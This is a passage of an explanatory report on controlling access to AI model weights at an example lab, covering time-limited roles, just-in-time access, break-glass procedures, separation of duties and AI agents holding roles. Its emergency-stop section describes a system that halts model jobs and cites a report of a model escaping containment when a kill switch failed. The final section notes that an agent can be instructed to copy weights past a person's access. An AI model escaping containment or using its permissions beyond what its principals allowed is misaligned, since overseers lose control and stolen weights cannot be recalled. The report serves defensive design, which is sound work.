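Joshi and colleagues left open whether the system should stop a user's work when it disables the role, or let the work finish. In practice, the result depends on when the job requests permission. Wen's job requests it before moving each file, so the system denies the next request after 13:00 and he has to finish the following week. Igor's test requests it only when loading the weights at the start and when saving its results, so it keeps running after 17:30 but fails to save.

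Many cloud services add a delay of their own because they give the user an access token, a digital pass that is valid for a set time. According to Microsoft, after an administrator revokes someone's access, an application that relies on such tokens keeps working for that person until the token expires. In Microsoft 365, this used to take up to an hour by default, but Microsoft has since introduced a way to end sessions in near real time.

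If the system stops every long job when the role expires, it wastes computing, and people will ask for longer roles. If it lets every job finish, Wen can start a week-long copy at 12:59. The lab can instead give each job its own identity, permissions and end time. Igor's test, for example, would be allowed only to run checkpoint 41 and write results to one fixed folder until midnight.

### From schedules to just-in-time access

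A schedule suits Wen's maintenance, but Dana cannot predict when a training run will crash and she will need to open the checkpoint file. Just-in-time access replaces the schedule with a request. The person is eligible for the role, meaning they may activate it but have none of its permissions until they do.

Microsoft sells this as Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of its Entra identity service. As Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* explains, an eligible person who activates a role gets the same access as a permanent holder. At the example lab, it would work like this:

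1. Hilde makes Dana eligible for Trainer, with an end date if the lab wants one.
2. Dana asks to activate the role. She gives a reason and a duration, up to a maximum that the lab sets between one and 24 hours. She can also limit the request to particular resources.
3. If the lab requires it, she proves her identity again and an approver accepts the request.
4. PIM gives her an active assignment within seconds.
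5. PIM removes the assignment when the time is up, or earlier if she deactivates it.

Programs cannot carry out these steps, so they cannot hold eligible assignments. But an administrator can give a program an active assignment with a time limit, according to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*. Such an assignment would suit Igor's overnight test.

In the ANSI standard, an activated role is active only in the session that requested it. Activation in PIM instead changes the person's role assignment, so the permissions apply to the account rather than to one session. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* warns that someone can activate a role on one device and then use it from another. An intruder who is already logged in as Dana elsewhere can therefore use the Trainer role once she activates it.

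The same guide describes other settings that are weaker than their names suggest. A lab can require a ticket number, but PIM does not check that the ticket exists. The lab can also require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a phone prompt), but PIM may not prompt for it if the person has already used it in that session. A stricter setting requires a fresh login at each activation, but that login also covers any other role the person activates within the next ten minutes.

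Even after a role expires and PIM removes the assignment, an application that has stored a copy of the person's roles may continue to let them in, according to Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. A lab should test every system that holds weights for this problem.

### What shorter access is worth

If ten people have permanent permission to read the weights, the lab has 10 × 168 = 1,680 person-hours of exposure a week. If each of them instead activates the role twice a week for two hours each time, the total falls to 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 person-hours. An intruder who breaks into one of the ten accounts at a random moment has a 1 in 42 chance of finding the role active.

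Omar, the Auditor, can also compare the requests with the log of who read which checkpoint. Each request includes a name, a time and a reason, and twenty activations a week are few enough to check.

Fewer people may need the role than the lab first thought. When Microsoft introduced PIM internally, it reviewed who needed elevated access and cut the number of candidates for its most powerful administrator role by 83 percent. It also removed every permanent holder except one emergency account.

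But the figure of 40 hours assumes that an intruder cannot activate the role. The ten people are still eligible to activate it during all 1,680 hours, so if activation takes only a password and a plausible one-sentence reason, an intruder with the password has almost as much opportunity as before. An intruder who cannot activate the role can still wait in the account for a few days until the owner activates it.

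A dishonest employee with a valid reason to activate the role could steal the weights in a single activation. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, well within a two-hour activation. Shortening the activation to 20 minutes would not help much, since the thief could copy the rest next time.

Most of the protection against theft therefore depends on what the lab requires at activation. An approver makes a stolen password much less useful, particularly if they contact Dana to confirm that she sent the request. An approver offers less protection against Dana herself, because her run may really have crashed. To guard against her, the lab still needs a second person to approve each export of the weights.

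### Expiry and conflicting roles

Time limits can weaken separation of duty. A static rule already lets Dana approve her own checkpoint after she changes jobs, but people rarely change jobs. With just-in-time access, she could train the model in the morning, let the role expire and approve the release that afternoon. The lab can prevent this by applying its static rules to the roles people are eligible for as well as the ones they have active.

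Joshi and colleagues defined three strengths of static separation over time. If the lab applied them to Trainer and Release Approver, week by week, they would affect Dana as follows:

| Form | What it forbids | When Dana, a Trainer this week, could become a Release Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Both roles at the same moment | As soon as her Trainer assignment ends |
| Strong | Both roles in the same week | Next week |
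| Extended strong | Both roles at any time in the weeks the rule covers | Never, while the rule lasts |

The strong form suits hospital shifts. In the paper's example, a doctor may work days or nights in a given week but not both, and may switch the next week. To enforce this rule, the system has to keep a record of roles that have already expired.

None of these forms is quite right for checkpoints. The strong form lets Dana approve checkpoint 41 a week later, while the extended form stops her from approving models she never worked on. The history-based rule avoids both problems because it depends on who trained the checkpoint. *GTHBAC*, by Noorollahi Ravari, proposes a model that can add time conditions to such histories, for example to ignore anything older than 90 days. That cutoff would be a mistake here, since a fault that Dana planted would still be in the checkpoint after 90 days.

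The lab could check the history when Dana asks to activate Release Approver. Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)* describes how PIM can send each activation request to the customer's software, which allows or denies it. The software could look up the checkpoint Dana wants to approve and verify the ticket number. But once she has activated the role to review checkpoint 42, she could also sign the release of checkpoint 41, so the release system has to check the history again when she signs.

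## What should happen to these rules in an emergency?

Time limits, approvals and separation rules all depend on a working access system and someone available to answer requests. In an emergency, the lab may have neither. Its identity system may be down, so that nobody can log in, or the only person who can approve an export may be on a plane. Worse, an intruder may be copying the weights while the engineer who noticed waits for permission to act. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) observes that security systems rarely account for the risks of refusing access. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) points out that too little access is in effect a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

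Break-glass access lets someone override the normal rules in an emergency; the system records the override and somebody reviews it afterwards. Hospitals adopted it early, and their experience shows how easily an override becomes a routine way around the rules.

### Emergency access in hospitals

The name "break-glass" refers to fire alarms that people set off by breaking a glass cover. In a hospital, a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient on another ward. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), holds that in a crisis, making information available takes priority over privacy. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis on patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), repeats Rostad's point that most safety-critical systems, such as the controls of a nuclear plant, deny access in doubtful cases, while hospitals allow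 it.

A lab that guards weights is more like the nuclear plant. If Dana has to wait until morning to open a checkpoint, the lab loses some hours of computing, which is far less serious than a theft.

The simplest kind of break-glass access is a spare account with extra rights. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, list four steps for managing one:

1. Create the account in advance, while there is time to think about what it should be able to do.
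2. Keep its details where staff can reach them quickly, for example on a printed page or a smart card.
3. Monitor its use, and alert the security administrator when someone activates it.
4. Clean up afterwards, for example by changing the password.

HL7 (2025), a standard for health record systems, calls reports on emergency access "critical" for follow-up.

### Overrides inside the access rules

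A spare account usually allows far more than the emergency requires. Researchers have therefore tried to write the override into the access rules themselves.

Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that lets people go ahead on the assumption that they have good reasons. Administrators can audit the result and undo it if the access was wrong. This "optimistic" access has its own limits, which Povey called partially-formed transactions. The approach suits actions that the lab can reverse. If Wen overwrites the wrong checkpoint in a hurry, he can restore it from a backup. It is a poor fit for exports of weights, because nobody can undo a theft.

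Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third answer, "break the glass", to the standard's "grant" and "deny". They were introducing the model at a Portuguese hospital, where the law lets only a small group of staff see genetic information. *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) describes how it works. When a user requests something that the normal rules forbid, the system checks whether the user's role may break the glass for that operation on that object and, if so, offers the option. A user who accepts may have to give a reason. The system then sets a variable to "true" and carries out any obligations, such as emailing a manager, after which the same request succeeds. In a prototype for university records, a professor could read a student's confidential file directly, a lecturer could read it only after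 breaking the glass, and a student could not read it or break the glass.

Break-glass access also has to end. In Ferreira's model, the variable can return to "false" after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, after a set number of uses, or when somebody with permission resets it by hand.

In this model, the variable can cover any combination of role, operation, object and time period. If the lab ties it only to checkpoint 41, one person's emergency opens that file to everyone whose access depends on the variable. The lab should make the variable as narrow as possible and include the person's name. The permission to break the glass is also separate from the permission it unlocks. One role can break the glass and another can then read the file, so emergency access can still require two people.

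The model extends only core RBAC, so it has no separation-of-duty rules of its own. The lab has to exclude release signatures from break-glass access to stop Dana from using an emergency to approve her own checkpoint.

Brucker and Petritsch worked with whole policies instead of single variables. They write p ⊑ p′ when policy p is at least as restrictive as policy p′. If `p_reg` is the regular policy, an emergency level is any policy p that permits everything the regular one does and something more:

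`p_reg` ⊑ p and p ≠ `p_reg`

A separate policy determines who may switch each level on or off. An override succeeds only if an active level permits it. When several levels permit the same request, the system uses the one closest to the regular policy. Each level can have obligations, such as detailed logging or asking the user to confirm that the override is justified. If the system cannot fulfil every obligation, it denies the request, so an intruder who disables a required log cannot use the override.

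Brucker and Petritsch also describe the reverse case, in which an emergency takes rights away. The system then grants a request only if the regular policy permits it and no active emergency policy denies it. They mention briefly that certain applications need this, but it is probably the more useful of the two cases for protecting weights. During a suspected theft, the example lab wants fewer people to have access to checkpoint 41.

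Neither RBAC with a third answer nor emergency levels would help much if the identity system failed. In Ferreira's procedure, the request ends if the system cannot authenticate the user. Brucker and Petritsch consider spare accounts a security threat because someone may lose or steal them. They say their own model makes such accounts unnecessary, but this is true only while people can still log in.

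### When staff override the rules every day

The best evidence on how people use overrides comes from Norwegian hospitals. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that these were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites figures that appear to come from the same study. About 45 percent of users had authorised themselves to open records, and together they had opened about half of all patient records this way.

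Hystad also reports a study by Rostad of eight hospitals over one month. The hospitals' system had two kinds of override. The general one was meant for legitimate needs that the rules had not foreseen. Staff used it 54,096 times, for 17 percent of all the records they looked up. They used the emergency override 67 times.

The difference determines whether anyone can review the log. At five minutes per case, a reviewer would need less than six hours for the 67 emergencies but about 4,500 hours for the other overrides, which is a month's work for 28 full-time reviewers.

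Adding reviewers would not solve the problem, because the entries contained so little information. Rostad and Edsberg found that staff often chose a standard reason from a list or typed something uninformative. At another Norwegian hospital, according to Hystad, a third of the heaviest users did not deliberately choose a reason. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the override irritating and the rest said one gets used to it. A reviewer who looks for something unusual will not find a dishonest employee who clicks the same reason as everyone else.

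Software can narrow the search for misuse to a manageable number of cases. In a pilot project in Oslo, a program scored 7.3 million look-ups by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. But the method depends on misuse looking different from ordinary work, and a single export of weights by someone who exports them every week might not.

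Logging can also discourage people from doing their jobs. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1 percent of respondents admitted they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. If a lab treats every emergency as grounds for accusation, an engineer may hesitate to stop an attack.

These figures come from hospitals, where staff handle thousands of patients under time pressure and the rules favour access. A lab has fewer people and fewer files to protect, so it can more easily keep overrides rare, but it should still expect its researchers to use any convenient shortcut. Rostad and Edsberg found the logs useful when staff gave informative reasons, which showed how the normal rules could change to make the exception unnecessary.

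### Stopping a job without reading its weights

In many emergencies at a lab, someone has to stop something, such as a model misbehaving during an evaluation or a stolen account sending files out of the building. The responder does not need to open a checkpoint in either case.

OpenAI has built a system for the first of these. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

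1. A monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The 35-second delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache (a temporary store) of earlier permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service recovers, so an attacker cannot keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it.

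In this design, a person ordering a stop needs the job's ID but doesn't need access to the weights. The example lab can do the same by creating a "halt" permission that does not include read or write access.

People may take much longer to decide than the system takes to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after monitoring detected worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is sensible, but a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights well within that hour. By November, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitoring models could also pause some jobs directly, depending on the risk.

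Halting a model's output does not stop a person from copying its file, so the example lab needs more than one kind of stop:

| Power | Who may use it alone | Cost if it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Any employee | Idle machines, and the work since the last checkpoint |
| Freeze all exports of weights | Any employee | Late transfers |
| Suspend an account | Hilde or any team lead | One person cannot work for a few hours |
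| Take a deployed model offline | Paulo or any other team lead | Customers lose the service |

None of these powers lets anyone read a checkpoint. A spiteful employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, could use them to disrupt the lab, but the log would record which account was used, and Hilde could withdraw the permission. Halting a run by mistake wastes at most a few hours of training, which is much less serious than losing the model.

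Restarting after an emergency stop should take two people. Otherwise an intruder could reverse the stop. The lab also has to test these controls regularly, because an emergency stop can fail when the lab needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that this happened with OpenAI's earlier kill switch.

### The example lab's procedure

Emergencies that do require access to the weights should be rare. Suppose the cooling fails in the building that holds checkpoint 41 and its backups. Wen wants to copy the checkpoint to another site, which is not one of his fixed backup destinations, and Ruth, who normally approves exports, does not answer her phone. The lab's emergency rule changes who may approve the export, but it still requires a second person:

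1. Wen requests an emergency export and gives the checkpoint, the destination and the reason. His role lets him export the file once somebody has broken the glass, but he cannot break it himself.
2. Paulo or Hilde phones Wen to confirm that he sent the request, and then breaks the glass. Neither of them can make the copy.
3. The system gives Wen permission to make one copy of checkpoint 41, to that destination, within an hour.
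4. The system immediately alerts Omar and all the team leads, any of whom can freeze the export. If it cannot write to the separate log machine, it refuses the export.
5. The permission ends when the copy is complete or the hour is over. Once the building is working again, Wen deletes the emergency copy and Paulo checks that it is gone.
6. Omar reviews the case on the next working day. He compares the log with the request and asks whether the export could have waited. He cannot break the glass, so he never reviews his own decision.

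If nobody else answers, Wen has to wait, and the lab may lose the checkpoint. The lab can reduce that risk by keeping one of its regular backups in another building. A very small team that can't always have a second person on call needs other arrangements.

Teams should not relax the rules on releases in any emergency. If a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, Paulo can take it offline or return to an earlier version that Ruth has already approved. The bans on approving one's own request and editing the access log should also stay in force.

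This procedure fails if the identity system is down, because Wen and Paulo cannot log in. The lab therefore needs a spare account that does not depend on that system. The account is only for repairing the identity system, but anyone repairing it could also make themselves a Trainer. Hilde can therefore hold the password and Paulo the matching hardware key, with sealed spares in two separate safes in case either is away. Before they use the account, they freeze all exports with a switch that works without the identity system. The freeze stays on until Omar has compared the role assignments with the last good copy.

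Brucker and Petritsch note that people seldom use emergency processes and so rarely test them well. The lab should rehearse this one twice a year, including the repair and the freeze. Omar should also count real emergencies by cause. If Wen needs the override three times because he has too few backup destinations, Hilde should add one to the normal rules.

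## How can a small research team separate duties?

The lab's emergency export takes two people and an ordinary release takes three. A team of four or five may struggle to find enough people, especially when someone is ill. The team can work out in advance how many people its rules require, and that number depends heavily on the kind of rule it chooses.

### Duties as points, people as colours

To find the fewest people it needs, a team can draw each duty as a point and join two points with a line if one person may not perform both duties. It can then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour stands for one person, so the smallest number of colours that works is the number of people needed.

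For a release, the lab's list of conflicting duties gives four points and four lines:

- Train – Evaluate
- Train – Approve
- Evaluate – Approve
- Approve – Deploy

Training, evaluating and approving a model all conflict with one another, so each needs a different person. Deploying the model conflicts only with approving it, so the person who trains or evaluates it can also deploy it, and three people are enough.

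Adding the lab's other duties doesn't raise the number. Three people could fill all seven working roles and still keep the Access Administrator away from the weights:

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| First | Trainer, Deployer, Storage Operator |
| Second | Evaluator, Auditor |
| Third | Release Approver, Access Administrator |

This is the minimum the separation rules require, but it is a poor way to staff a lab. The first person's account could read, delete and deploy checkpoints, so the second approval for exports would be almost the only safeguard.

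Dropping a rule can reduce the number of people needed by one. If the lab let Evaluators approve releases based on their own reports, the remaining lines would form a chain, Evaluate – Train – Approve – Deploy, which needs only two colours. One person could train and deploy while the other evaluated and approved. A two-person team can therefore stop people from approving models they trained, but nobody besides the evaluator checks the test report.

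### Covering for one absence

Three people are enough to cover the three conflicting duties only if nobody is ever away. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, by Li, Tripunitara and Wang, works out how many people a task needs when some may be absent. Here, s is the number of absences the team wants to cover.

With permanent exclusive roles, each person can hold only one of the three duties, so every duty needs s + 1 holders:

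people needed = 3 × (s + 1) = 6, when s = 1

With history-based separation, a person may perform any duty but only one of them on the same checkpoint. If everyone is qualified for all three, one spare person can cover for anybody:

people needed = 3 + s = 4, when s = 1

Suppose the lab forms a four-person team of Dana, Igor, Ruth and Nadia on this basis. If one of them is away, the other three can take one duty each.

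The figure of four assumes that everyone can perform all three duties well enough, that only one person is away at a time, and that whoever starts a duty finishes it. The last assumption is the most likely to fail, because training can take weeks. If Dana falls ill halfway through a run and Igor completes it, both count as trainers. Only Ruth and Nadia can then evaluate and approve, and the release has to wait if either is away.

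If j people have trained a checkpoint or its ancestors, a team using the history-based rule needs j + 3 people to cover an absence during evaluation and approval. A team with permanent roles and j Trainers needs j + 4, because it must have two Evaluators and two Release Approvers. Once two or more people have worked on a model, the history-based rule saves only one person.

That saving has a price:

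| | Permanent exclusive roles | History-based separation |
|---|---|---|
| People needed for one absence | 6 | 4 |
| Duties each person may perform | 1 | 3 |
| People who can alter a checkpoint | 2 | 4 |
| What the lab must record | Who holds which role | Who did what to each checkpoint and its ancestors |

Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* that a rule requiring different people for two steps still lets one person hold permission for both. An intruder who breaks into any of the four accounts can therefore alter checkpoints, whereas with permanent roles only two of the six accounts would allow this. Just-in-time access can reduce this risk, but the team still has to keep records, because a single missing entry could let Dana approve her own model.

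Li and colleagues also found a way for four people to manage with fixed permissions and no history. The team splits the release into six permissions and gives each one to a different pair:

| Permission | Holders |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dana, Igor |
| 2 | Dana, Ruth |
| 3 | Dana, Nadia |
| 4 | Igor, Ruth |
| 5 | Igor, Nadia |
| 6 | Ruth, Nadia |

Any two people lack the permission that the other two share, so two can never complete a release. Any three have all six permissions, so the team can spare one person. But the scheme guarantees only the number of people, not who does what. Suppose permission 1 is writing the checkpoint and permission 6 is signing the release. No one holds both. But Dana and Igor both hold permission 1, and one of them also holds the permission to write the evaluation report, whichever of the other four it is. That person could train a model and report on it. A team of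 four therefore needs the history to separate three duties that all conflict.

### Will enough people be left to finish the work?

The example lab has seven employees, yet it cannot cover even one absence, because only Ruth can sign a release. Li and colleagues devised a way to state the missing requirement, which they call a resiliency policy:

rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩

After any s people drop out, the remaining people must still be able to form d separate teams of at most t people, and each team must have all the permissions in P. The idea arose after Hurricane Katrina, when an organisation might have had to send teams to several places while some of its staff could not get to work.

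Resiliency and separation of duty are competing goals. A lab needs both kinds of policy to describe what it wants, because it could satisfy every resiliency policy by giving everyone every permission, and every separation policy by giving nobody any.

Checking a resiliency policy is NP-hard in general, but it is simple if the lab needs only one team and that team can be any size. The lab counts the holders of each required permission, and the smallest count must be greater than s, the number of absences the policy must tolerate. At the example lab the smallest count is one, so s can only be zero.

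Counting the people qualified for each step doesn't reveal conflicts between steps. Dana and Igor can both write evaluation reports, but if Dana trained the checkpoint and Igor is away, nobody may write the report for that checkpoint. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li (2007) studied the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether an organisation can assign a qualified person to every step without breaking a rule. They proved it NP-complete by translating a colouring problem into it, with steps as points and users as colours.

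The hard cases in that proof have far more steps than users, which is rare in practice. When the only rules are that certain steps need different people, Wang and Li's method takes time proportional to at most:

kᵏ⁺¹ × n

Here k is the number of steps and n is the size of the whole problem, including the list of users. The method works because the program can leave any step with at least k qualified people until last. The other steps use at most k − 1 of those people, so at least one is always available. The program only has to search for assignments to the steps with fewer than k qualified people. For a four-step release, the first factor is 4⁵, or 1,024, however many people the company employs.

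*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (Crampton, Gutin and colleagues, 2015) proved that a similar approach works for resiliency, as long as the rules do not depend on the identity of particular people. According to *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015), all the constraints in the ANSI standard meet that condition. The example lab doesn't need a clever method, because seven people and four steps give 2,401 possible assignments, and a short script can try them all for every possible absence.

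The timing of absences matters too. Wang and Li defined three levels of resiliency, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Static:** some people are away when the work starts, and nobody else leaves.
- **Decremental:** people may drop out along the way, and they don't come back.
- **Dynamic:** people come and go, with a limit on how many are away at once.

*Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) shows that even the static check is probably harder than workflow satisfiability, because an assignment must exist for every possible set of absences. The decremental and dynamic checks are PSPACE-complete, like the analysis of administrative rules.

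A release that takes a week calls for dynamic resiliency, because different people may be away on different days. Suppose Dana has trained a checkpoint. Igor, Ruth and Nadia may evaluate it, but only Ruth and Nadia may approve it. If any one of the three is away all week, the other two can finish. But suppose Igor is ill on Monday and Ruth writes the evaluation report instead. On Thursday Igor is back but Nadia is away, so Ruth is the only available approver, and she cannot approve her own report. In Wang and Li's model this counts as failure. A real team can usually wait a few days for Nadia. It could also have waited for Igor to write the report, which would have left both Ruth and Nadia eligible to approve it.

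When a team cannot wait, an administrator usually either gives someone extra permissions, against the policy, or cancels the work (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017, *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*). Crampton and colleagues suggest looking for the "least bad" plan. The organisation gives each violation a penalty score and keeps two totals, one for steps assigned to people without permission and one for breaches of rules such as separation of duty. It can then see how much one total would have to rise to lower the other.

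If Igor is away, for instance, the lab might let Wen run a fixed set of tests, although he is not an Evaluator, or let Dana test her own model. Wen seems the better choice if the tests need little judgement. If they need a lot, neither person's report would be very reliable, and the lab should postpone the release.

### Substitutes for a missing colleague

When a team cannot split a duty, it can add a compensating control, a substitute safeguard such as a later review. Auditors have long accepted these controls in small firms. In its guidance *Staff Views* (2009), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, suggests that smaller public companies hire outside parties for some duties, or have managers review transactions, check reconciliations and count assets from time to time.

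One of its examples is a furniture supplier that keeps key components in a locked storeroom. The storekeeper has access to both the components and their records, so a theft would be easy to hide. The purchasing manager therefore makes spot checks and compares the stock with the accounts. The software also stops the storekeeper from changing the general ledger.

Applying this example directly would not protect weights. A stock count reveals stolen components because they are missing, but someone who steals a checkpoint by copying it leaves the original in storage. Counting the stored files and checking their hashes would therefore detect only deletion or tampering. The lab can instead count the copies leaving the building by comparing network records with approved exports.

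A small team has several substitutes to choose from:

| Control | What the team does | Prevents harm or reveals it? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed approver | Someone from another team or an outside firm approves an export or release beforehand | Prevents |
| Automated check | The storage system refuses unknown destinations, and the deployment program refuses a file whose hash is not in the signed record | Prevents if it blocks the action; reveals if it only sends an alert |
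| Later review by an outsider | Someone compares recent releases with their test reports each month | Reveals |
| Logs kept by another team | The team's own administrators cannot edit the record | Reveals |
| Rotation | A colleague takes over a duty for two weeks | Reveals what the usual holder was hiding |

GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal managers to prioritize controls that prevent problems. This priority suits model weights because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The prospect of being caught may still deter an employee, but it will do little to deter a foreign intruder.

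A small team's money is probably best spent on borrowing an approver from outside. If an outsider approves every release, the team has to supply only a trainer and an evaluator, so three team members can cover one absence, provided the outsider has a stand-in. Exports are easier for an outsider to judge than releases. The outsider has to check where the file is going and whether the person really asked for it, whereas approving a release requires knowing the tests well enough to notice a missing one.

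Rotating duties can conflict with history-based separation, because each person who takes a turn at training a model becomes ineligible to evaluate or approve it. The team should rotate storage and administration instead. Whoever maintains an automated check can switch it off, so changes to the check need a second person's approval, as do changes to the access rules.

None of these controls help if the boss can tell everyone to skip them. Accountants call this management override, and the PCAOB treats it as a separate risk. In one PCAOB example, a small utility company's audit committee regularly asks managers outside finance whether they have seen signs of override. At a small lab, the outside reviewer should report to the board, not to Nadia.

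### Can an emerging lab run two-party control?

Two-party control is Anthropic's name for having a coworker approve each request for access. In 2023 the company wrote that "even emerging AI labs, without large enterprise resources, can implement these controls". It gave no headcount or evidence for the claim, but the small number of people needed supports it. A request takes two people, or three if the lab wants to cover an absence, and cloud companies sell the software.

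The administrator's access is harder to control. At a three-person lab, one of the researchers probably also runs the approval system and could grant access without asking anybody. As with its emergency account, the lab can give one person the owner's password and another the hardware key. An emerging lab can do the same. But two-party control over access does not separate training, evaluation and approval, which takes at least four people with cover for one absence. These figures all hold only if the second person actually checks what the first is doing.

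### When the second person does not really check

Colleagues on a small team know each other well, and some may be friends or a couple. Wang and Li note that collusion is much more likely between close relatives, and they let an organisation require that two steps go to people who have no conflict of interest with each other. In their example, nobody who has a conflict of interest with the author of a university grant proposal may review it. Such rules mean a team needs more people. If Dana and Igor are married, they count as one person, and the four-person team can no longer cover every absence. Rank causes a similar problem, because Dana may hesitate to refuse a request from Ruth, who appraises her work.

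Approving requests out of habit is probably a more common problem than collusion. Suppose an approver gets five requests a day, or about 1,250 a year, and only one request every ten years is dishonest. An approver who accepts everything unread will make no mistakes in most years and will save a lot of time. The resiliency models cannot measure this danger because they count any qualified second person as a complete check. The Norwegian hospital logs are full of stock reasons, which suggests that a routine check can become a formality.

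A lab can test how often its approvers accept false requests. Omar could send one false export request a month, set up so that nothing leaves the building if someone accepts it. If the approvers accept three of the twelve in a year, the lab should assume that a thief's request has a fair chance of succeeding. Twelve tests give only a rough estimate, but telling approvers about the tests may make them read requests more carefully. Requiring approval only for exports also helps, because approvers then have fewer requests to read.

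The system should choose who approves each request. If a researcher can pick the approver, they can choose a colleague who approves requests without reading them, and so can an intruder using the researcher's account.

Secret projects have fewer people who can approve requests. If only three people may know about a model, the team can separate its duties but cannot cover an absence, so the lab has to tell a fourth person or accept delays. The lab can avoid this choice for exports, because an outside approver can check the file's code name, size and destination, and phone the requester, without learning what the model does. Evaluating a secret model requires knowing about it, so if the lab refuses to tell anyone outside the project, the project's members will be evaluating their own work.

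Two people who agree to steal a checkpoint can defeat any two-person rule. In a team of four where anyone may approve anyone else's export, there are six such pairs. Requiring an outside approver cuts these to four, all of which include someone who doesn't work with the team every day. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, devised a notation for rules that combine a number of people with their qualifications. In it, the lab could write this one as:

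Researcher ⊗ Outsider

The symbol ⊗ means that two different people must fill the two places. For exports to anywhere outside the company, the lab could add a second researcher:

Researcher ⊗ Researcher ⊗ Outsider

A theft by this route would then take three conspirators. The team would need three researchers and a stand-in for the outsider so that such exports could still happen when someone is away.

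## Can an AI agent hold a role or count as the second person?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps and operating tools such as a command line. The 2004 ANSI standard limits users to human beings and mentions "intelligent autonomous agents" only as a possible extension.

That omission mattered little in 2004. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and runs many of their experiments, so a request to read a checkpoint often comes from a program acting for someone. A lab has to decide whose name and permissions the program uses for such a request.

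*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei, 2026) argues that access control has always assumed that trusted code fixes the possible requests in advance, whereas an agent chooses what to request. This contrast is weaker for RBAC than Wei suggests, because Dana also chooses what to request. Responsibility is a more important difference. ANSI defines a role as including both the authority and the responsibility that come with a job. The example lab can give an agent Dana's authority, but it cannot discipline or sue the agent, so a person has to carry the responsibility.

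### Three ways to let an agent train a model

Suppose Dana wants to try a new training method. She asks an agent to start a run from scratch, fix whatever breaks overnight and save the result as checkpoint 63. The agent needs to write the checkpoint and read it back after a crash.

The easiest way is to start the agent inside Dana's own session, with Trainer active. This also lets the agent overwrite every other experimental checkpoint that Trainers may write. The separation rules still work because the system counts everything the agent does as Dana's work, so she may not evaluate or approve checkpoint 63. The agent cannot sign a release because she cannot. But if a fault turns up, Omar cannot tell from the log whether Dana planted it or the agent made a mistake. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability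 to prove who did something. The problem would be worst in Ruth's session, where an agent could sign a release she had never read.

NIST instead recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. If the lab gives the agent an account and a permanent Experiment Runner role, the agent can reach only the checkpoints of runs it started, and the log shows what it did. However, the history-based rule may fail. The system records the agent as the only trainer of checkpoint 63, so Dana is allowed to write the evaluation report on a model she had the agent train. Anyone who can instruct the agent can also use its permissions. Igor is not a Trainer, but he could ask the agent to copy the checkpoint to a folder he can read.

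A lab can avoid both problems by giving the agent part of Dana's access for one task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call this a grant and note that the organisation's own policy also limits it. If `s` is Dana's session when she makes the grant, then:

permissions in the grant ⊆ `avail_session_perms(s)` ∩ permissions the lab allows agents to have

Dana's grant might let the agent read and write checkpoint 63 until eight the next morning. The log would list both the agent and Dana.

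| | Dana's session | The agent's own role | A grant for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything Dana's active roles allow | Everything its role allows, whoever is asking | Checkpoint 63, until morning |
| Name in the log | Dana | The agent | The agent, acting for Dana |
| Can Omar find the person responsible? | Yes, but not whether she or the agent acted | Only if the lab also records who gave the instructions | Yes |
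| Static separation | Holds | Covers the agent but not the person directing it | Holds, because the agent cannot exceed Dana's access |
| History-based separation | Holds | Fails | Holds if the system also counts Dana as a trainer |

To make history-based separation work with agents, the lab needs to look behind each account. Let `behind(x)` be everyone who directed agent x, including through other agents. If x is a person, `behind(x)` is just that person. The rule for approving a release becomes:

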